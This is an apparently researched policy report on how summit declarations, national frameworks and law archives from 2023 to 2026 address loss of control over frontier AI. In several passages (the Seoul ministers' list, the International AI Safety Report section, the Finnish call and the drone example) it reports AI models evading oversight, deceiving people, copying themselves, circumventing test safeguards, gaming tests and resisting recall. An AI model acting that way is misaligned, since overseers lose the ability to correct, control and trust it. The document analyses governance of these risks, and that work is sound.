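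The governments that signed the declaration asked developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". They also agreed to build a shared body of evidence and to develop national policies that include safety testing. Addressing frontier AI risk could be called the declaration's core aim, because the closing agenda deals only with frontier AI. But it is one aim among several, since the paragraphs on rights and fairness would make sense without it.

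The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two very different texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed one of them, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and supported the new AI safety institutes, but did not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into much more detail. Their statement, which appears with the leaders' text in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), recognises that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The ministers listed ways in which this might happen:

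- The model gets round its safeguards.
- It manipulates or deceives people.
- It copies or adapts itself without explicit human permission.

The Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024 was more precise about how people might lose control of AI than the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which referred vaguely to "issues of control." But the ministers in Seoul wrote "severe" instead of "catastrophic," so searching the two texts for "catastrophic" could wrongly suggest that governments had lost interest.

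The ministers also planned to identify *thresholds*, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer added safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds. A threshold might be that a model can copy itself to an outside server during a test and keep running there without permission. A developer whose model reached that point would have to show that its safeguards prevented this in practice. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

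This is again one aim among several, and a more concrete one than before. China, however, signed neither Seoul text.

### Paris and New Delhi

The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", does not include the proposals on thresholds. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The statement does not mention catastrophe, severe risks or human oversight of frontier models. Praise for an earlier summit on safety hardly counts as naming the risk, so the statement's grade is "no mention".

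According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government complained that the text said too little about national security and offered too little practical clarity on global governance. Britain thus wanted more about serious risks, so its refusal was not a rejection of the subject.

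A year later the summit moved to India. The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) covers seven topics, including skills, energy use, scientific research and access to computing. The paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the concerns of Bletchley. In it, the participants say that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI remains important and recognise the value of "industry-led voluntary measures".

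The words "risk" and "safety" do not occur anywhere in the declaration. "Voluntary" occurs ten times.

This was also the declaration with the most support. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), in Fortune, put the total at 88 countries and international organisations, and the ministry's list has since reached 92, including the US, the UK and China. Fortune judged the week big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". The number of supporters can't fully explain the mild wording, although each extra government is one more that might object to a sentence. The US, China and India were all at Bletchley too, and that declaration still included the word "catastrophic". India also wanted its summit to be about who benefits from AI, and the declaration focused on that subject.

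### Two institutes with new names

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. The timing made the change look like part of the same retreat.

In the announcement, ministers said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and enable fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute therefore gave up bias, a present harm, as a focus but kept working on loss of control, which is in its published research agenda. In July 2025 it launched an international fund of about £15 million for alignment research.

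The American change went further. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as an end to censorship and regulation imposed "under the guise of national security". The department said the centre would evaluate "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in AI systems from rival countries. It did not list loss of control among the centre's tasks.

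Both institutes therefore kept an interest in some catastrophic risks, since a biological attack planned with AI could kill on a global scale. They differed over dangers that need no attacker. The word "demonstrable" favours risks that testers can already measure over failures that nobody has yet seen. But a mandate in a press release is only a rough guide to an institute's daily work, and the centre could still test for deceptive behaviour as part of a security evaluation.

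### What the expert reports say about loss of control

The governments at Bletchley had also commissioned a scientific review of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit.

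As in the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues count something as loss of control only if there is no clear way to regain control. They present it as a hypothetical future scenario and add that some experts consider outcomes as severe as human extinction credible. In their account, experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not cause it, but disagreed widely about the years ahead. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention.

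This discussion is much plainer than any in a summit declaration, and governments from every side of the argument had helped choose the people overseeing it. It was only one part of a long report, which listed loss of control as one of 13 risks, alongside others such as bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage and the concentration of the AI market.

The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It narrowed its scope to risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, and reduced the number of risks covered from 13 to eight. It dropped the separate sections on bias, copyright and the environment but kept the one on loss of control. The report described early signs of abilities relevant to loss of control in existing systems, though not at a level that would let them escape control. It also found that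 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust.

The five-point scale fits these reports badly because their mandate is to summarise evidence, not recommend policy. Based on the assessment alone, "one aim among several" is a fairer grade for both editions than "afterthought".

### China's framework and the *Qiushi* essay

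In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee, working under the country's internet regulator, issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Most of it concerns familiar problems such as data leaks, biased output and fraud, but the last item in its list of ethical risks describes a future in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and ends up "attempting to seize control from humans".

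The closest countermeasure is a call for emergency controls on AI used in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. Those controls would be just as sensible for a system that broke down. The first edition describes the risk vividly, but its treatment of the risk fits the definition of an afterthought.

The committee published version 2.0 a year later. It added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, which calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. This moved loss of control from the end of a list of ethical problems to the short set of principles that govern the rest of the document, so version 2.0 qualifies as "one aim among several". The change is one of the clearer ones that can be traced between versions of a document, and it runs against the trend in the summit declarations. The revision came between the Paris and New Delhi summits,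 when joint statements did not address the subject. Neither version is law, and the principle does not require anyone to run a particular test.

In November 2026, stronger language appeared in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, a mechanism I. J. Good proposed in 1965, could even threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

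The essay shows that Chinese officials can now discuss extinction in a journal meant to explain the party's thinking. It does not commit the government to anything, and three months of summits had given the party's writers other reasons to take up the topic.

### The return of loss of control in late 2026

On 16 September 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, listed "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Few people think inequality could end the human species, so "existential" here probably means little more than "extremely serious". Guterres also argued that isolated pauses in AI development would not work if nobody could verify them.

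Five days later the President of Finland's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its opening paragraph refers to recent cases of capable systems circumventing testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities. Earlier official texts had mostly presented such behaviour as a future possibility. According to the journalist Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported the document, which calls for mandatory testing and raises the possibility of an international oversight body.

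The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. Its signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a particular focus on misuse and on "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The full text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has several commitments that bear directly on the problem:

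- Developers will put in place ways to shut down the models they operate, including during training and internal use.
- Developers will disclose known risks and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", support independent evaluation.
- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels for concerns about systemic risks.

The signatories also saw value in sharing information about "AI control incidents", but promised only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism might help.

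Almost every paragraph of the Paris Call concerns the safety of the most capable models, and it does not mention bias or discrimination. Safety therefore counts as a core aim of the Paris Call, the only joint declaration here to receive that grade. The grade could be disputed because the stated ambition is "safe adoption", which is partly a commercial goal.

The governments' copies of the text differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent priorities. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add "verification", which would let somebody check whether promises to manage risks are being kept.

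The lists of signatories differ too. The Canadian page lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Dutch page lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remains open to new endorsements.

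The missing signatories matter more than these discrepancies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak. The text sets no shared limits on risk, so the thresholds that ministers had wanted by early 2025 were still missing 21 months later.

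On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, with independent oversight. He has no means of enforcing that deadline. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), in The Express Tribune, reported that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told reporters that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of computing power for poorer countries, which had been a theme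 in New Delhi.

The wording of the joint declarations shows what happened to the language over three years.

| Joint declaration | Strongest description of the harm | Words for the control problem | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "issues of control" | One aim among several |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | "broad range of risks" | None | No mention |
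| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "severe risks" | "evade human oversight" | One aim among several |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Risks to "information integrity" | None | No mention |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "potential security aspects" | None | No mention |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | "serious harm" | "loss of control" | Core aim |

In the summit texts, the word "catastrophic" appears only once, in the Bletchley Declaration. The problem of controlling AI disappears from these texts twice and returns under a different name each time. The two summit texts between the Seoul ministerial statement and the Paris Call contain no equivalent phrase. During those 30 months, however, the expert reports and the Chinese framework covered loss of control at greater length than before.

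Signatories of the Paris Call chose to join a text on frontier safety, whereas a summit declaration needs wording that nearly every attendee will accept. The United States and China, the two biggest AI powers, signed the vague New Delhi declaration but not the more specific Paris Call. The Call is therefore better evidence of what a willing group will now put in writing than of a change in either country's position.

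### Three meanings of "control"

Most of these documents use the word "control", but not always to refer to the same problem. The Bletchley Declaration, the Paris Call and Guterres's speech to the Security Council on 24 November 2026 differ in who is supposed to control what.

| Text | Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | "appropriate human oversight" | People supervise AI in areas such as housing, hiring and health care. |
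| Bletchley Declaration | "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | A frontier model acts against its makers' intentions. |
| Paris Call, Dutch government copy | "loss of control" | A misaligned or highly autonomous model acts outside human direction. |
| Paris Call, Dutch government copy | "model operations within their control" | A company runs the model itself and is able to switch it off. |
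| Guterres | "human control over the use of force" | People, not machines, decide whom to kill in war. |

One way to separate the meanings is to ask whether the problem would remain if the AI did exactly what its operators wanted. Suppose an army orders a drone to pick its own targets, and the drone does so flawlessly. The army has not lost control in the Paris Call's sense, because it could recall the drone at any moment. But a commander chose to give the decision away, which violates the principle that Guterres defended in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A bank that lets software refuse loans with no human review has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the drone instead ignored the recall order and disabled the radio link, the army would have lost control in the Paris Call's sense, and a rule requiring commanders to make the final decision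 would not fix that.

The promise applies only to operations within a company's control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people can run copies on their own machines. The promise does not cover those copies because the developer can't shut them down.

The ordinary meaning sometimes goes with large dangers too. In the same speech, Guterres called the integration of AI into nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe" and insisted that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that launched missiles exactly as instructed would still be under control in the Paris Call's sense.

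## How widely has the concern spread across laws and national strategies?

Most AI laws and national strategies don't mention loss of control. Among 684 US federal documents, a language model found 38 (5.6%) that refer to AI pursuing its own goals, and only 10 of those set out detailed measures against it. About three times as many refer to dangerous capabilities, a broader category that includes help with weapons and cyberattacks. African governments' strategies focus on economic development and present harms. No available study assesses Asian or Latin American strategies in the same way.

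### What the AGORA archive contains

The largest body of evidence comes from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Purdue University launched it in July 2024. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, explains that the archive includes only documents that "directly and substantively" address AI. Screeners leave out any text that mentions AI only in passing or in a preamble, such as the "findings of Congress" in a bill.

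AGORA also splits large, mixed laws into separate records. The annual US defence authorisation act, for example, has a few AI provisions scattered through it, and each can become its own document. If Congress passed one defence act with 19 AI provisions and one law on loss of control, AGORA would hold 20 documents, and only 5% of them would concern loss of control. The effect is probably large, because most of the 147 AI-related laws from January 2020 to March 2025 in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* came from defence acts.

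### How a language model graded the documents

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) tested a way to measure which risks AI governance documents address. The team, from CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. It then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents against a list of 24 risks.

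Six documents are too few to test a model on rare risks. If a risk appears in 5.6% of documents, a random draw of six would contain no example of it about 71% of the time. The comparison may therefore have revealed little about how well the model recognises passages on AI that pursues its own goals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes a systematic validation study as ongoing and says the team uses spot-checks to find errors in the meantime.

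CSET reported that the most covered risks in the pilot were governance failure, security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the devaluation of human work. An update on 9 April 2026, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), extended the mapping to more than 1,000 documents. This time the MIT AI Risk Initiative listed the five most and five least covered risks. Each list kept the same three risks, with unreliable systems and privacy added to the most covered, and concentrated power and environmental harm added to the least covered. The two categories closest to loss of control, "AI pursuing its own goals" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", are in none of these lists.

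The two rounds can't show whether concern about loss of control grew between them. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a Substack summary of the update by learnbydoingwithsteven, reports that the team replaced a five-point scoring scale with a three-point one and rewrote the model's instructions. Even with identical scoring, adding about 50 documents could hardly change the share that mention a given risk. If 53 of the first 950 documents mentioned it and 10 of the next 50 did, the share would rise only from 5.6% to 6.3%. A better test would sort the documents by year of introduction.

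### The two categories closest to loss of control

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the federal documents from this mapping and gives figures for every category. The 684 documents include proposals as well as enacted laws, and each had its last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. "Minimal" coverage means a mention of no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures. "Good" coverage requires explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph.

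| Risk category | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| **AI possessing dangerous capabilities** | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| **AI pursuing its own goals** | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
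| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 |
| Risks from interacting AI systems | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |

Only five of the 24 categories are mentioned less often than "AI pursuing its own goals". But about 26% of the documents that mention it give it good coverage, compared with 22% of those that mention security vulnerabilities.

The category also extends beyond loss of control to any AI behaviour that conflicts with human goals or ethical standards, including reward hacking, so a rule about a customer service program that games its performance target could qualify. "Dangerous capabilities" is wider still. It covers abilities that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunction, such as weapons development, cyberattacks, deception and self-copying. A defence document about enemies who use AI to design weapons would count even if it never suggested that people might lose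 control of AI. Such documents may explain why more federal documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, since 415 of the 684 also mention national security.

Between 123 and 161 documents, or 18% to 24%, mention at least one of the two risks. The exact number depends on how many mention both.

These grades translate only roughly into this report's five-point scale. Good coverage corresponds to "one aim among several" or "core aim", so at least 10 federal documents (1.5%) would reach that level on AI pursuing its own goals. Most of the other 28 documents are probably token mentions or afterthoughts. Some could rank higher, because a short recommendation without procedures would still count as minimal coverage.

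Every document has equal weight, so a narrow bill that never passed counts as much as a major executive order. The Substack summary reports that 44% of the legally binding documents in the wider archive are in force, 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals. A mention in a defunct bill is evidence of what one group of legislators wanted, but not of what the law requires.

Hung and colleagues also warn that thin coverage doesn't prove a lack of regulation, since AGORA leaves out general laws that apply to AI without naming it. This omission matters more for risks like biased hiring programs, which existing civil rights law can address, than for systems that resist shutdown, which few general laws were written to cover.

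### Why errors matter more for a rare risk

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model it used to score documents tends to report that a document covers a risk when it merely contains governance-related language. The clearest case is "governance failure". Under the scoring rules, a document that sets up an oversight committee shouldn't count unless it explains how oversight might fail. The model applied this rule so poorly that the Initiative's *AI Governance Map* disavows the finding that governance failure is among the most covered risks.

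The same rate of false matches distorts the count for a small category far more than for a large one. Suppose the model finds every relevant document but also wrongly tags 3% of the irrelevant ones. If 18 of the 684 documents really discussed AI pursuing its own goals, the model would add about 20 false matches from the other 666 and report 38, so more than half of its matches would be wrong. For security vulnerabilities, it would add about 11 false matches to 321 real ones, so only about 3% would be wrong.

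The table shows how many real cases the published figures would imply at different error rates. These rates are invented because the team has not published one for these categories.

| Irrelevant documents wrongly tagged | AI pursuing its own goals | Dangerous capabilities | Security vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38 | 123 | 332 |
| 1% | 31 | 117 | 328 |
| 3% | 18 | 106 | 321 |
| 5% | 4 | 93 | 313 |

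If the model wrongly flagged 5% of irrelevant documents, almost all the apparent matches for AI pursuing its own goals would be errors, but security vulnerabilities would still rank first by a wide margin. The real error rate may differ between categories, and the model may also miss relevant documents, which would make the true numbers higher. Someone could settle the matter for AI pursuing its own goals in a few days by reading the 38 matches and a random sample of the other documents.

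### Prominent texts are not typical

The problem of control comes up more often in the best-known texts than in the archive as a whole. Three of the six joint declarations compared in the previous section mention it, against 5.6% of the federal documents. However, enforceable rules are rare for any risk. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored governance frameworks on each category of risk, using 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. Only 2% of the scores reached 3, almost all of them in the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act.

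About one in 18 of AGORA's federal documents mentions AI pursuing its own goals, although the joint declarations alone could give the impression that control is a leading concern of AI governance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* likewise reports that risks specific to frontier AI tend to be underrepresented across the stages of developing and using AI.

The federal figures exclude state laws, some of which are important exceptions. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* tracked 27 AI-related laws that 14 states enacted between 2023 and 2025. At least two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, address risks from frontier models. Two out of 27 is a small share, but many leading AI companies are based in California, so a single law there can affect more frontier developers than dozens of federal provisions on military procurement.

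### African strategies

AGORA consists mostly of English-language documents from the US, so it can't show how far the concern has spread around the world. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines Africa, which AGORA barely covers. It draws on national AI strategies and policy frameworks from 13 African countries and the African Union, plus 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026.

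They distinguished *proximate safety*, which concerns harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance and biased decisions, from *structural safety*, which concerns longer-term problems, including concentrated power, weaker democratic accountability and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. Structural safety includes loss of control but is much broader.

All 14 strategies scored high for their emphasis on development. Attention to safety varied much more, both in the strategies and in the speeches and statements.

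| Prominence of safety | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium to high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

The gap between strategy and speeches is widest in Ethiopia and Nigeria, where safety is two grades less prominent in what leaders and ministers say than in the national strategy. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI".

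The grades combine both kinds of safety, so a government can get a high grade without having considered loss of control. Iluobe and Selvan found that safety passages overwhelmingly concern disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and rarely discuss structural risks in depth. They say Morocco goes further than any other African country in stressing the risks of advanced AI.

Iluobe and Selvan's conclusion that structural risks get seemingly no attention at all goes further than their evidence. Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of technology platforms, which look like concentrated power and dependence on foreign technology under other names. They also don't report checking whether separate readers would assign the same grades. Their narrower finding, that African governments seldom discuss advanced systems escaping human control, is easier to accept. It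 may understate the pattern, because most African countries have no AI strategy and the study covers the most engaged ones.

One explanation is that governments short of money for health, schools and electricity treat AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan argue that safety can't wait for development because disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already happening in Africa. Their argument is stronger for these present harms than for loss of control, which isn't yet visible and would be hard for these governments to prevent. By a figure they cite, Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine learning and large language models, so a Zambian law on frontier developers would apply to almost no one. Iluobe and Selvan argue that African governments should instead press their interests in international forums, where they have little presence. Only one African country belongs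 to the international network of AI safety institutes.

### Asia and Latin America

The evidence for Asia is mixed and consists of individual documents. The second version of China's safety framework gave loss of control more prominence, while the New Delhi summit declaration did not mention it. Neither document shows what a typical Asian strategy contains. The review of 200 ethics guidelines by Corrêa and colleagues doesn't show this either, since it covered only 37 countries and mostly predates ChatGPT.

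Latin America has no regional framework for AI governance. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026), a report on reducing catastrophic AI risk, says a common approach is unlikely, partly because of political uncertainty, scarce resources and dependence on foreign technology firms. It recommends starting with non-binding agreements and a shared understanding of the risks. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a forum post by a Brazilian writer, maps the people and projects in the region working on catastrophic risk, but this doesn't show whether the region's laws address it.

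National bills are more common. Chile, Peru, Brazil and El Salvador have all introduced or advanced AI legislation, and several of these initiatives focus on risk classification, fundamental rights and accountability, according to Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation*. The word "risk" in these bills is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. In the EU's scheme, "high-risk" usually describes an ordinary system in a sensitive setting, such as software that screens job applicants. A legislature could copy that classification in full without adopting the EU's rules on loss of control, which fall under the separate category of systemic risk.

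## What drove the shift?

The shift had more than one cause. Donors and research institutes had built up a pool of experts by 2021, early enough to have contributed to the first government texts on catastrophic AI risk. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 best explain why the subject then spread so quickly. Officials could quote open letters and well-known scientists, and company leaders were able to discuss the risk with a prime minister. Published records document the grants, jobs and meetings, but the evidence that any of them changed a particular text is mostly timing.

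### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected authors |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes and donors built a supply of experts and papers | A steady rise that starts years before ChatGPT | Staff of the funded institutes |
| Scholars deliberately joined long-term and present concerns | More texts that cover both, from 2019 onwards | Teams drawn from AI ethics and AI safety |
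| ChatGPT and GPT-4 made advanced AI seem near | A jump in 2023, with research papers following a year or so later | Many newcomers with no link to the institutes |
| Open letters and famous scientists made the concern respectable | A jump after March or May 2023 | Officials who quote the letters or appoint the scientists |
| Companies gained from the framing | A rise when regulation threatens, and a fall if the framing becomes costly | Executives and the people they fund or advise |
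| Newer models showed greater capability and misbehaved | A rise in 2025 and 2026, with references to specific behaviour | Testers, and governments with little earlier interest |

Several of these predictions point to the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind ChatGPT, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI on 30 May. Yearly counts can't separate events a few weeks apart, so the years before and after 2023 are more informative.

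### Institutes and donors

The institutes were founded well before the surge. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) reports that Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and that the Future of Life Institute followed in May 2014. It also reports that Elon Musk later gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial.

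Critics most often discuss a different donor, Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of its money. The foundation is close to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of whose members give priority to existential risk. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, reported these grants:

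| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million |
| CSET, at Georgetown University | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million |
| First group of Horizon fellows, who work in government and think tanks | 2022 | Nearly $3 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million |
| RAND, a think tank, for work on risks from advanced AI | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
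| RAND, for work on biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million |

About $127 million of the $151 million in this list went to OpenAI and CSET by 2021, early enough to have contributed to the shift in 2023. The early funding is also consistent with the official texts published before ChatGPT. Specialists from the institutes gave evidence to both British parliamentary inquiries, and the White House cited their work on forecasting in 2016. They may well have influenced the sentence on misaligned AGI in Britain's 2021 strategy, but their access to officials doesn't prove that they wrote it.

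Supply alone explains the later growth less well. In the LessWrong count, the share of safety papers with a verified link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder fell sharply after 2019. If the institutes had produced most of the new work, that share should not have fallen so much.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) attributes part of the idea's move into the mainstream to the large sums that Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund. FTX went bankrupt that November, the month of ChatGPT's release, and the fund dissolved. Governments took up the subject in 2023 despite the loss of this funding, which suggests that new money did not determine how quickly the idea spread. The evidence isn't conclusive, because earlier grants had already paid for staff and other donors kept giving.

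*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of the case for existential risk, reports that the Future of Life Institute received a gift of more than $600 million in 2024. If that date is right, the gift can't have caused the 2023 shift. But the press report the paper cites is also from 2024, so the money may have arrived earlier.

Political scientists have a way of explaining how a supply of experts can sit idle for years and then matter a great deal. An *epistemic community* is a network of experts whom others accept as authorities on a policy question. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies the idea to people who work in AI, using five conditions under which such networks tend to persuade governments:

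- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- The field has respected data, involves technical systems, and fits the goals of existing institutions.
- The experts get involved early, or while the work is still technical.
- They are credible, and more united than their rivals.

In 2016, specialists in catastrophic risk had some access and were early to the subject, but few politicians considered it urgent. ChatGPT later made it prominent. On this account, the donors and ChatGPT both contributed to the shift, and each had more effect because of the other. The paper appeared in 2020, so its framework wasn't built to fit the events of 2023.

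### Papers that tried to join the two camps

Three papers from this period tried to end the dispute between people who worried about present harms and people who worried about distant ones. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued in 2019 that dividing the field into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake because the two sets of problems are connected. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that these labels mix up how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. A researcher could, for example, study an extreme harm from a system that already exists.

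In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a more political proposal, based on the legal idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Suppose a government proposes a public register of serious AI incidents. One group wants it because welfare software has wrongly cut off payments, and another because a future system might evade its operators. Both can support the register without agreeing on which danger is greater.

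Later official texts closely resemble what these authors recommended. The Bletchley Declaration covers both bias and loss of control. The testing priorities in the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) also cover both, with discrimination and effects on democracy under "societal impacts" and loss of control under its own heading.

The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because the practice of combining these concerns is older than the papers. The Asilomar Principles listed both privacy and superintelligence in 2017. Diplomats also have their own reason to combine concerns, since a text that covers everyone's worries attracts more signatures. At least two of the authors, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Maas, worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so these papers are also partly a product of the research community that donors funded.

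### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

If the bridging papers had united the camps, ethics and safety researchers should have begun writing papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often they do. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues for machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or security. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

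The study labelled each paper by the terms it matched: 44.6% matched only safety terms, 45.9% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both. It then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set.

In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community, compared with the roughly half expected if researchers had ignored the division when choosing co-authors. Among collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the two communities counts in each community's figure but only once in the overall one.

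The separation is therefore large, though perhaps not as large as it looks. The calculation that reproduces the published figure sorts every collaboration into two camps, but 51% of the authors in the network had published work that matched both lists of terms. The study apparently either left these mixed authors out or assigned each to a side. Leaving them out would remove many of the people most likely to connect the two communities.

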